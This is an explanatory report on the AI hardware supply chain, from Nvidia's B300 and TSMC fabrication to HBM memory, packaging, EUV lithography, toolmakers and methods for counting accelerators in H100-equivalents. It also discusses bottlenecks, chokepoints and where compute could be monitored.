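# The AI compute supply chain beyond Nvidia GPUs and data centres

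## What has to happen before a data centre can run AI

The AI compute supply chain is the network of firms, factories and materials behind the hardware used to train and run AI models. Most of that hardware ends up in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. An AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in its accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Writers on AI policy call the computing power that such chips provide "compute".

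Nvidia designs chips but leaves nearly all the manufacturing to other companies, many of them in Asia. Its B300 accelerator is a good example to follow through the supply chain because it was the company's main product at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of that year. Its successor, Vera Rubin, has since brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

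### The B300 from design to rental

Nvidia's engineers first use specialised software to work out how the 208 billion transistors (tiny switches) in the B300 chip should connect. Design ends with the "tape-out", when the designer sends the finished plans to the manufacturer. *Nvidia tapes-out B300 Blackwell, says report* (Clarke) cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the B300 had reached this point. Nvidia announced the chip at its GTC conference in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025), but the work must start long before the announcement. In November 2026 Nvidia's plans already extended to a generation called Feynman, due in 2028 (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026), so the company probably works on several generations at once.

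The plans go to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips designed by others. The B300's foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which has roughly 90% of world capacity for processors this advanced. TSMC starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across, and builds up circuits on it layer by layer. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The finished wafer holds dozens of dies, the individual chips that are later cut from it. Epoch AI estimates that 50% to 85% of dies usually work, with lower rates for larger ones. The B300 needs two working dies, each about as large as the printing process allows. Epoch AI places the manufacture of the dies about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships. In its more detailed methodology, the time from finished wafer to shipment is about ten weeks.

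Meanwhile, other factories make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. Nvidia says each B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies, so 96 memory dies holding 288 gigabytes serve two processor dies. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports that the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a B200, a close relative of the B300, and found eight stacks from SK Hynix. The next stage can't begin without the memory, so it has to be on hand at least eight weeks before shipment.

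That next stage is advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies and the memory stacks into one unit. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the parts sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment. It also makes the supply chain more dependent on Taiwan than the foundries' locations suggest. TSMC makes some dies for Blackwell, the B300's generation, in Arizona, but all of them still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. TSMC has promised CoWoS capacity in Arizona before 2029, but by then Blackwell will no longer be the current generation.

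Chips are tested before and after packaging. The first test takes place while the dies are still part of the wafer, and testing and cutting the wafer together take one to four weeks. The final test is included in the eight weeks already counted. The early test is worth the time because when a package fails, its good dies and memory are scrapped too. Specialist contractors do part of this work, and TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from one of them, Amkor.

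A finished accelerator has to be built into a server before anyone can use it. Companies such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro assemble these servers. The largest standard version of the B300 system is a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 accelerators, 36 ordinary processors and the networking that lets the accelerators work as one machine. Nvidia's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* reports that the preceding version of this rack has 1.2 million parts. Dell's workers slide trays of chips and network switches into the frame, then test the complete rack. The account is promotional, but it gives some idea of the pace, reporting that one customer chose Dell to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in six weeks.

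The racks then go into a building that already has power, cooling and network connections. The cloud companies that buy most of them took about two months to bring Blackwell racks into service, based on Kerravala's statement that Vera Rubin took about a month, half the earlier time. The building, and especially its grid connection, can take years.

After that, a customer can rent the chip by the hour. In October 2026, the list price of one B300 ranged from $7.10 an hour at Modal, a smaller cloud firm, to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud, according to *NVIDIA B300 pricing*, compiled by Thunder Compute, which also rents out GPUs. At the lower rate, a year of continuous use costs about $62,000. The list omits the different prices paid by customers who reserve capacity in advance.

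Manufacture and packaging take 16 weeks and installation takes about eight, with server assembly in between, so the whole process from silicon to rental lasts about half a year. This is a rough total, and the stages partly overlap. Because of this delay, a jump in orders, a factory accident or a new trade restriction in January may not affect the number of working accelerators until summer. The chips that Nvidia sells in one quarter used up wafers and memory mostly in the quarter before.

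### What the short picture gets right, and where it misleads

It makes sense to think first of Nvidia and data centres, because Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators and data centres are where the chips draw power. In the three months to 25 October 2026, $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue came from its data-centre business. Nvidia's B300 uses up to 1,400 watts, so the accelerators alone in a full rack can draw about 100 kilowatts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. That figure covers all data centres, including those used for streaming films and storing email. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the national electricity supply.

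This is not a reliable basis for estimating the world's AI computing capacity, though it may be enough for discussing the stock market or a local planning dispute.

Nvidia's sales cover only part of the supply of AI chips. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so these chips can be used to train models without ever being sold as chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon produced about 335,000 of its Trainium2 accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, and that Nvidia used about 59% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity that year, leaving roughly 41% for other companies. Sales can also miss chips that Nvidia has had made but not sold. When the US government restricted exports of the H20, a model for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Nvidia was left with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that had no buyer but had already used wafers, memory and packaging.

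Forecasts based only on demand can overestimate how many accelerators will be built. Orders are growing and cloud companies have the money, but Nvidia can only sell what its suppliers can make. It does not seem to take that supply for granted. Its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and Shilov put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

A picture limited to GPUs and data centres also leaves out companies and governments that could halt production. ASML sells no accelerators and runs no data centres, but nobody can equip a new factory for leading-edge processors without it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that states can restrict exports of processors, manufacturing equipment, design tools or cloud services, while firms can ration scarce capacity or refuse customers. It also cautions against assuming that any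 one of them controls the whole chain, because American designers depend on Asian factories, the factories on foreign machines and materials, and the machine makers on specialised components from several countries.

### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the stage of the supply chain whose capacity limits how many accelerators can be made at a given time. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that one firm or state could cut off everyone downstream, whether or not capacity is short.

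Memory and packaging, rather than EUV lithography (the printing step that depends on ASML), limited how many accelerators could be made in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. The rest of those dies went into phones, PCs and other products, so an accelerator designer who wanted more could outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS had few other buyers to outbid, so making more accelerators required more capacity. EUV lithography was still a chokepoint, because no other firm could have replaced ASML if it had stopped supplying machines. Existing factories would have kept running for a time, but new ones could not have got the EUV machines they needed.

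The electricity needed to run accelerators, by contrast, can be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint for AI. In parts of West London, grid capacity ran so short that from 2022 some housing developers were told they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Marciniak names the cluster of data centres along the M4 motorway as one cause among several. The grid was the bottleneck for anyone who wanted to build another data centre there. But no company or government supplies electricity to data centres everywhere, and a developer whom the London grid cannot serve can look for a site elsewhere.

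Bottlenecks shift faster than monopolies. The tightest stage was packaging in late 2024 and memory by the second half of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, and Epoch AI expects advanced processor manufacture to tighten next. ASML remained the only seller of EUV machines throughout this period.

Published work does not use "chokepoint" and "bottleneck" consistently, which makes it easy to misread. Epoch AI calls CoWoS capacity a "critical chokepoint" when discussing its shortage, while Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI economy is, treats a high concentration score as the sign of a "genuine bottleneck". The evidence is a safer guide than the label. Figures on capacity and orders help show how much the chain can produce, and the number of suppliers helps show who could stop it.

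Akimitsu also argues that the danger with an upstream input such as gallium, a metal that comes almost entirely from one country, is losing the supply altogether. Such an input is a tiny part of the product's cost, so doubling its price would hardly matter. This seems right for gallium but fits high-bandwidth memory much less well. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 60% of what the four big designers spent on chip components in 2025, so a rise in its price does harm even without an embargo.

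### Three questions that lead to different firms

People analysing compute usually ask how much hardware the supply chain can produce, who profits from it, or who could restrict or monitor it. Different companies matter for each question, so it helps to settle which one is being asked.

How much the supply chain can produce depends on its bottleneck. At the end of 2025 the bottleneck was the three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the better-known chip designers had less influence on total output. If the memory makers have sold everything they can make, a bigger order from Nvidia changes who gets the memory, but the supply doesn't grow until somebody expands a factory.

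Nvidia is central again when we look at who profits. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so only about 25% of its revenue went on the direct cost of what it sold. A list of sole suppliers is a poor guide to who earns the most. Being scarce or irreplaceable helps a firm charge more, but how much more depends on its contracts, its costs and what its customers could do instead. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because a firm may have won its share by being more efficient.

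Firms at chokepoints, and the governments with jurisdiction over them, can restrict access. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose 2019 work Akimitsu draws on, wrote that a state with legal authority over a central point in a global network can deny others access and gather information from what passes through. Gathering information is the basis for monitoring. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute lends itself to both denial and monitoring because the hardware is physical, countable and made by very few firms.

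Some stages of the supply chain are better suited to monitoring than to restricting supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, would start by monitoring memory production, the manufacture of processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with EUV machines. Server assembly would be a weak place to cut off supply because many firms can do it, in places including Asia, the United States and Mexico, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes it as much harder to trace than the earlier stages. But inspectors who want to know how many finished accelerators exist and where they are headed have a reason to monitor it, because this is where accelerators are installed in the machines that customers will use.

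## Counting all the accelerators and the firms that design them

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, but Google and Amazon disclose little about the accelerators they design for themselves. To add up all accelerators, an analyst first has to choose whether to count chips, dollars or computing capacity.

### Chips, dollars and H100-equivalents

A count of chips gives a small, old accelerator the same weight as a large, new one. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 20,700 v4i TPUs in the last two months of 2022, with the combined capacity of 1,440 Nvidia H100s. One seventh-generation TPU, from late 2025, has the capacity of 2.3 H100s, or about 33 v4i TPUs. Companies also count chips differently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said six million Blackwell GPUs had shipped by October 2025, but he was counting dies, and each GPU contains two.

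Dollars are the right unit for measuring who earns the money, but they exaggerate Nvidia's share of supply because Nvidia charges outside customers a high margin, while Amazon gets its own chips at close to cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. The Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, so a tally in dollars would make Amazon's capacity relative to Nvidia's look less than a third of what it really is.

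Most estimates of capacity therefore use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second on 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. These figures are for "dense" operations, so they exclude any speed gained by skipping zeros. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

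This rating compares chips' specified arithmetic speeds and ignores differences in memory and software. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent although it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which helps when a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and less accurate for other work. Some of the speeds are also guesses. For example, Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit figure.

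### Getting from revenue to chips

Companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money:

number of chips = accelerator revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ the model's average price

For Nvidia, the revenue figure comes from the company's accounts, which separate computing hardware from networking. Computing brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls, and takes prices from press reports and analysts. It estimates that the H100 and H200 sold for an average of between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024. For the same revenue, the lower price implies over a quarter more chips than the higher one.

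Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 15% error on Blackwell is respectable for an outsider's estimate, but large enough to matter when comparing two quarters.

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue to start from, but it buys them from Broadcom, the US chip company that handles their production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Around 65% of that came from accelerators, and Google accounted for roughly 90% of the accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then applying Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at about 60%. A seventh-generation TPU costs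 Broadcom around $5,000 to make and Google around $12,000 to buy.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed mix of models. $12 billion would buy a million seventh-generation chips, or nearly three million of the cheaper v6e at about $4,100 each. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, its estimate of TPU capacity rose by 36% while the number of chips rose by only 5%, according to its *Changelog*. Amazon's total changed more, falling from about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, a number Epoch AI had inferred largely from the size of Amazon's data centres, to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure.

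### Each designer's share

In Epoch AI's series, Nvidia's share of total capacity sold to date fell from 100% in early 2022 to about 65% at the end of 2025, when Google had 18%. The split of new chips in the last quarter of 2025 looks similar. The figures below come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which appears to use Epoch AI's data. The last column excludes the two companies that design chips mainly for their own use.

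| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, last quarter of 2025 | Share | Share without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 89% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | – |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 7% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | – |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 4% |

The omission removes 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the total, and makes a company with two-thirds of supply look like a near-monopoly. The error can be larger for a single company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost four million of them TPUs. Counting only the chips Google bought from other designers would therefore capture about a fifth of its total.

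Nvidia's 100% share at the start of the series is partly an artefact of Epoch AI's coverage, which begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google (apart from that incomplete entry for late 2022) and 2024 for everyone else. Google had been using TPUs since 2016, as SemiAnalysis notes, so Nvidia's true share in 2022 was below 100%, though the series can't show by how much. The missing early data have little effect on the figure for the end of 2025, because sales have grown so fast that those of the last two years make up most of the stock.

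Indirect evidence suggests that Google is still gaining in 2026. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Broadcom Q3 2026*, 2026). Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue is about 2.5 times its quarterly average between February and October 2025. The market research firm TrendForce expects Google to receive 70% to 80% more of its own chips in 2026 than in 2025 (郑, *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, 2026). It also expects Broadcom to use 22% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, up from 13%. Nvidia's share of new capacity has probably fallen below 65%, unless the greater speed of each Vera Rubin chip has made up the difference.

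AMD is the main alternative to Nvidia for customers who want to buy GPUs rather than design their own chips. Its Instinct GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Early in 2025, US export controls on its model for China and weak demand for the new MI325X hurt sales, which recovered when the MI350 series arrived that summer. In 2026 AMD signed large supply deals with Meta and Anthropic. To win Meta's business, AMD offered it the right to buy about 10% of AMD's shares at one cent each, which suggests how hard it is to draw a big customer away from Nvidia.

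Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading accelerators. Measured by rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI capacity in China, after the US government tightened its controls on the H20.

Epoch AI thinks the designers missing from its main count, such as Intel, Cerebras and Microsoft, probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock. A smaller company can add little to the total. For example, Cambricon, a Chinese designer that Epoch AI has since added, sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025. Each is equivalent to roughly a quarter of an H100, so the year's sales were less than 1% of what Nvidia shipped in three months.

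### From a specification to a finished layout

All these companies design chips in much the same way, using software from the same few suppliers. They first specify the chip's speed, memory and power use, then describe its circuits in a language that resembles program code. The remaining steps depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. One set of EDA programs simulates the circuits to find mistakes. Another translates the description into logic gates, the small circuits that carry out basic operations such as "and" and "or". A third positions the gates and draws the wires between them. The last set checks that signals arrive on time, that every part of the chip gets enough power, and that the foundry can print the layout. The company then sends the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

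Designers also license circuits that other firms have designed and tested. The British company Arm licenses processor cores, including those in the 36 ordinary processors in Nvidia's B300 rack. Engineers have to choose such a core near the start of a design because the rest of the chip and its software must fit around it. Inside an accelerator, the licensed parts are more often the circuits that connect it to its memory or to other chips. These may come as finished layouts for a specific manufacturing process, which designers can insert at the positioning stage.

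Three firms dominate EDA: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German company Siemens but has its main base in the United States. Over the decades they bought many smaller toolmakers, and Synopsys and Cadence also license ready-made circuits. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because EDA software is of little use for a new manufacturing process until the foundry has shared its rules and tested the software against them, and foundries do this years ahead with suppliers they already know. Customers are also cautious, because a mistake found after tape-out can mean new masks (the stencils for printing the circuits), which cost millions of dollars, and months of delay while the factory makes the chip again.

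The same caution makes it impractical to switch supplier in the middle of a project. The engineers could keep the original circuit description, which is in a standard language, but they would have to rewrite the scripts that control the EDA software, position and wire the chip's components again, and repeat the checks. Licensed layouts might need new checks too. A designer who loses access to EDA software can still order chips from a finished design but may be unable to complete the next one, which is why the US government could use EDA as leverage against China in 2025.

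Nvidia now has a stake in this business, having invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025. TBPN Digest (2025) explains the investment as an attempt to get design software running on GPUs, since much of it still runs on ordinary processors.

### Who does the work on a custom accelerator

A custom accelerator is one that a large cloud or AI firm designs mainly for its own use, usually with a partner. For most TPUs, Google decides on the architecture, which covers what the computing units do, how many there are and how data moves between them. Broadcom turns this into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and manages the supply of parts.

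This arrangement spares Google a lot of work, but it's expensive. Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory and adds 15% to 20% to its price, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments*. The markup grows as memory takes up more of the cost of each chip. Google has therefore brought in the Taiwanese company MediaTek to supply the die that carries data in and out of the package, while Google designs the main computing die and buys the memory itself.

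In August 2026 Google added Marvell, another US chip company, as a supplier for work that includes accelerators for running trained models and chips that control memory and networking. Marvell gave Google the right to buy its shares. Google earns most of that right in 240 steps, one for each $500 million of custom-chip revenue, or $120 billion in total. Broadcom remains a supplier, with an agreement to develop and supply Google's chips and rack components through 2031, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026). Google seems to be adding suppliers to get more chips and better prices.

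Amazon does more of the work itself. In 2015 it bought the Israeli start-up Annapurna Labs for $350 million. The team designs chips in Austin and tests them in full-size servers, according to Fortune (2025). Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip still help with the design, but they earn much less from it than Broadcom does from the TPU, which is a large part of why the Trainium2 costs Amazon so little.

Meta works with Broadcom on its MTIA chips. In March 2026, Meta said it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has disclosed little about its own accelerator, Maia.

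Chips designed with a partner are easy to count twice. Broadcom had $20 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025, and Google paid about $12 billion of that for TPUs. A table that lists $20 billion for Broadcom and $12 billion for Google's TPUs totals $32 billion, which is 60% too much.

The risk of double counting has grown now that some TPUs go to outside customers. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, a second-hand account, describes a deal in which Broadcom sells about 400,000 seventh-generation TPUs directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion. Counting these chips under both Google, as the designer, and Broadcom, as the seller, would overstate the total by 920,000 H100-equivalents, almost as much as all the TPU capacity shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Crediting each chip only to the company whose architecture it uses avoids the problem.

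When the count is in dollars, the double counting can continue further up the chain, because Broadcom's price already includes what it paid TSMC and the memory makers. Adding those suppliers' $5,000 to Broadcom's $12,000 would value a seventh-generation TPU at $17,000. To total the whole chain, an analyst has to subtract what each firm paid its suppliers before adding up the revenues.

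## Tracing the processor to its factory and the factory's machines

After tape-out, the foundry turns the finished layout into a set of masks and uses them to print the chip in a factory called a fab. Dozens of companies design accelerators, but very few run fabs that can make them, and those fabs depend on a handful of toolmakers.

### From a blank wafer to working dies

A fab builds a processor from the bottom up, first the transistors and then many levels of wiring, repeating roughly the same cycle for each of dozens of layers. A machine deposits a thin film of material, such as an insulator or a metal, over the whole wafer. Another coats the film with resist, a liquid that changes chemically under light. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and a developing chemical washes away either the exposed or the unexposed part, depending on the type of resist.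 The fab then etches the film, usually with an electrically charged gas that removes it wherever no resist protects it. It strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and measures it to find flaws and check that the new pattern lines up with the one below. Between these steps, the fab also heats the wafer, polishes it flat and implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts.

Process names such as "3 nanometres" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip. They now label a generation of technology, and one company's 3-nanometre process may differ from another's.

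Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A single flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. Take a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one go, on a wafer 300 millimetres across. To estimate how many fit, engineers divide the wafer's area by the die's and subtract the incomplete dies around the edge:

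dies per wafer ≈ π × 300² ÷ (4 × 800) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 800) ≈ 88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 65

Suppose the process leaves 0.05 fatal flaws per square centimetre, a plausible number for a mature process, though foundries keep the real ones secret. A die of 8 square centimetres then has 0.4 flaws on average. If the flaws fall at random, the share of dies with none is:

yield = e^(−0.4) ≈ 67%

About 43 of the 65 dies work, enough for 21 accelerators with two dies each, like the B300. With twice as many flaws, yield drops to 45% and the wafer gives only 29 good dies. About 640 phone processors of 100 square millimetres fit on the same wafer, and their yield falls only from 95% to 90% when the flaws double. This is one reason phone chips usually move to a new process before accelerators do.

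Some flawed dies are still usable, because an accelerator contains many copies of the same computing block and its designer can include spares and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 such blocks, and the main server version uses 132. Nvidia can therefore sell a larger share of its dies than the formula suggests. Anyone who estimates the number of accelerators from the number of wafers needs to know whether a quoted yield includes only perfect dies or all usable ones.

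### One manufacturer behind competing designers

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design different accelerators, but all four rely on TSMC to make them. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that ordinary processors, GPUs and custom accelerators all use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that TSMC works with its customers to divide the wafers between them. A cloud company that buys half its accelerators from Nvidia and half from AMD therefore has some protection against a design fault or a price rise at either one, but none against an accident at TSMC. An analyst has to look up the foundry, process and fab location behind each product to find out how diversified a buyer is. Huawei is the main exception among the large designers, since its accelerators now come mostly from China's SMIC,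 which export controls prevent from buying EUV machines.

The cost of building a fab keeps most would-be competitors out. A new leading-edge fab can cost more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*, and a company has to fill it with orders to earn that back. A designer unhappy with TSMC can't switch foundries quickly either. Wei said that choosing a foundry was "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", because the designer has to learn the process, try it out on test chips, and wait while the foundry prepares capacity and raises output. He said this takes about five years in total.

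Wei has an obvious interest in making a switch sound hard, and his five-year estimate includes the time needed to prepare new capacity. Moving to a process already in production at a foundry with spare capacity should take less time. But a finished chip layout fits only one foundry's process, so a designer that suddenly lost TSMC's output couldn't send the same layout to Samsung.

TSMC is growing very fast for a company of its size. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report with a transcript of its October 2026 earnings call, gives third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, 68% of it from high-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators and server processors. TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to be about 44% higher than in 2025. It planned to invest $60 billion to $64 billion that year, and in July it said that 70% to 80% of this would go into advanced processes.

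Wei put the number of factories under construction at nearly 20. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan, some of them for packaging, and another five or six abroad. It usually stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but has made an exception for 3 nanometres, the generation that Nvidia uses for Vera Rubin. TSMC expects new 3-nanometre fabs to start volume production on this schedule:

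| Location | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second fab) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (additional fab) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second fab) | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work, which increases 3-nanometre supply without a new building but reduces 5-nanometre supply. In July Wei still described the gap between demand and supply as very big. But he doesn't build whatever customers ask for. He joked that every customer tells him the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth", and TSMC checks the progress of data centres itself to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

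Samsung and Intel are the two established alternatives to TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had chips from 2-nanometre-class processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first such product was not expected until the third. That is a technical achievement, but the products were Samsung's own phone processor and Intel's own laptop processor. A flaw rate that would ruin most large dies can still leave enough working small ones to sell, so an early phone chip is weak evidence that a foundry can make accelerators in volume. Samsung can pay for new fabs out of its large memory profits, and Intel has the support of the US government. An analyst on TSMC's July call said several US companies were in talks with its rivals.

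Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, is trying to make 2-nanometre chips at a new site in Hokkaido, with government help. It aims for volume production in 2027 and has no earlier generation of its own to learn from.

Elon Musk's proposed Terafab, a chip-manufacturing complex in Texas, might not be an alternative to TSMC. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reports that the two sides were discussing a role for TSMC but disagreed over who would be in charge. Wei insisted that TSMC must run any plant it takes part in. Musk wrote that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would sublease part of it at most. If TSMC runs Terafab, the complex would add capacity and spread it geographically, but buyers would still depend on the same manufacturer.

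### How an EUV machine makes and steers its light

All of these companies need EUV machines. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. No ordinary lamp or laser produces enough EUV light for a factory, so the machine makes it from molten tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of the tin per second through a vacuum chamber. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet with a weak pulse that flattens it, then a strong one that turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that it glows in EUV.

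Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A curved mirror collects the light from the plasma, and others direct it onto the mask, which is a mirror with a pattern on it. The last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. Even the best mirrors lose about 30% of the light at each reflection, which leaves less than 3% after ten, so the machine needs a very strong source. The mask and the wafer move in step during each exposure, and the machine then goes on to the next die.

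ASML became the only seller of EUV machines because it persisted with a technology that took more than 30 years to reach the factory. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), produced by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, with the Boston Consulting Group, describes this history. Researchers in the United States and Japan began working on EUV in the 1980s and first demonstrated it in 1986. ASML later developed it with money and help from its future customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and spent $8 billion of its own to bring it into production from 2018. The Japanese firm Nikon still sells DUV machines but gave up on EUV. A newcomer would have to repeat the research and then persuade a chipmaker to risk a multibillion-dollar fab on an unproven machine.

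It would also need suppliers. ASML's machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 companies, and some of the most important parts come from firms that are hard to replace. Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. ASML bought Cymer, the American light-source company, and owns a minority stake in Zeiss's chip-optics business. VDL in the Netherlands builds the vessel around the light source, and Britain's Edwards supplies the vacuum system.

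ASML is therefore a chokepoint that depends on other chokepoints. If Zeiss stopped delivering mirrors, ASML would soon have to stop delivering machines. Existing fabs also need spare parts and maintenance, so a long interruption would gradually reduce their capacity.

The next generation of EUV machines, called High-NA, prints finer detail but exposes only half as much area at a time. Accelerator dies often fill the entire area that current machines expose, so designers would have to split such a die into smaller ones or print it in two halves that match perfectly at the join. TSMC plans to adopt High-NA in 2030, later than some competitors, and Wei expects the machines to be mature and cheap enough for mass production by then.

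### The other toolmakers

A fab needs many other kinds of equipment besides EUV machines to make a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) counts more than 50 types of chipmaking equipment in a market worth $110 billion. Lithography, deposition, and the removal and cleaning of material make up 70% of that market. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron together hold 70% to 80% of sales in both deposition and removal. KLA, also American, leads in inspection and measurement.

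The supply of particular machines is even more concentrated than these totals show. The shares below come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which draws on the Emerging Technology Observatory's Supply Chain Explorer. The data are from around 2021, so they are a better guide to which firms matter than to exact shares today.

| Type of machine | Main makers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition with plasma | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 91% |
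| Deposition in tube furnaces | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron | 84% |
| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 96% |
| EUV exposure | ASML | 100% |
| Exposure with the most advanced DUV | ASML (the rest is Nikon's) | 91% |
| Etching of conducting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 84% |
| Etching of insulating layers | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 96% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | 72% |
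| Writing masks with electron beams | JEOL, NuFlare | 91% |

Discussions of AI rarely mention the Japanese specialists Kokusai, Screen, JEOL and NuFlare. Yet a fab needs machines that coat wafers with resist as much as it needs EUV machines, and in 2021 two Japanese companies sold nearly all of the coating machines.

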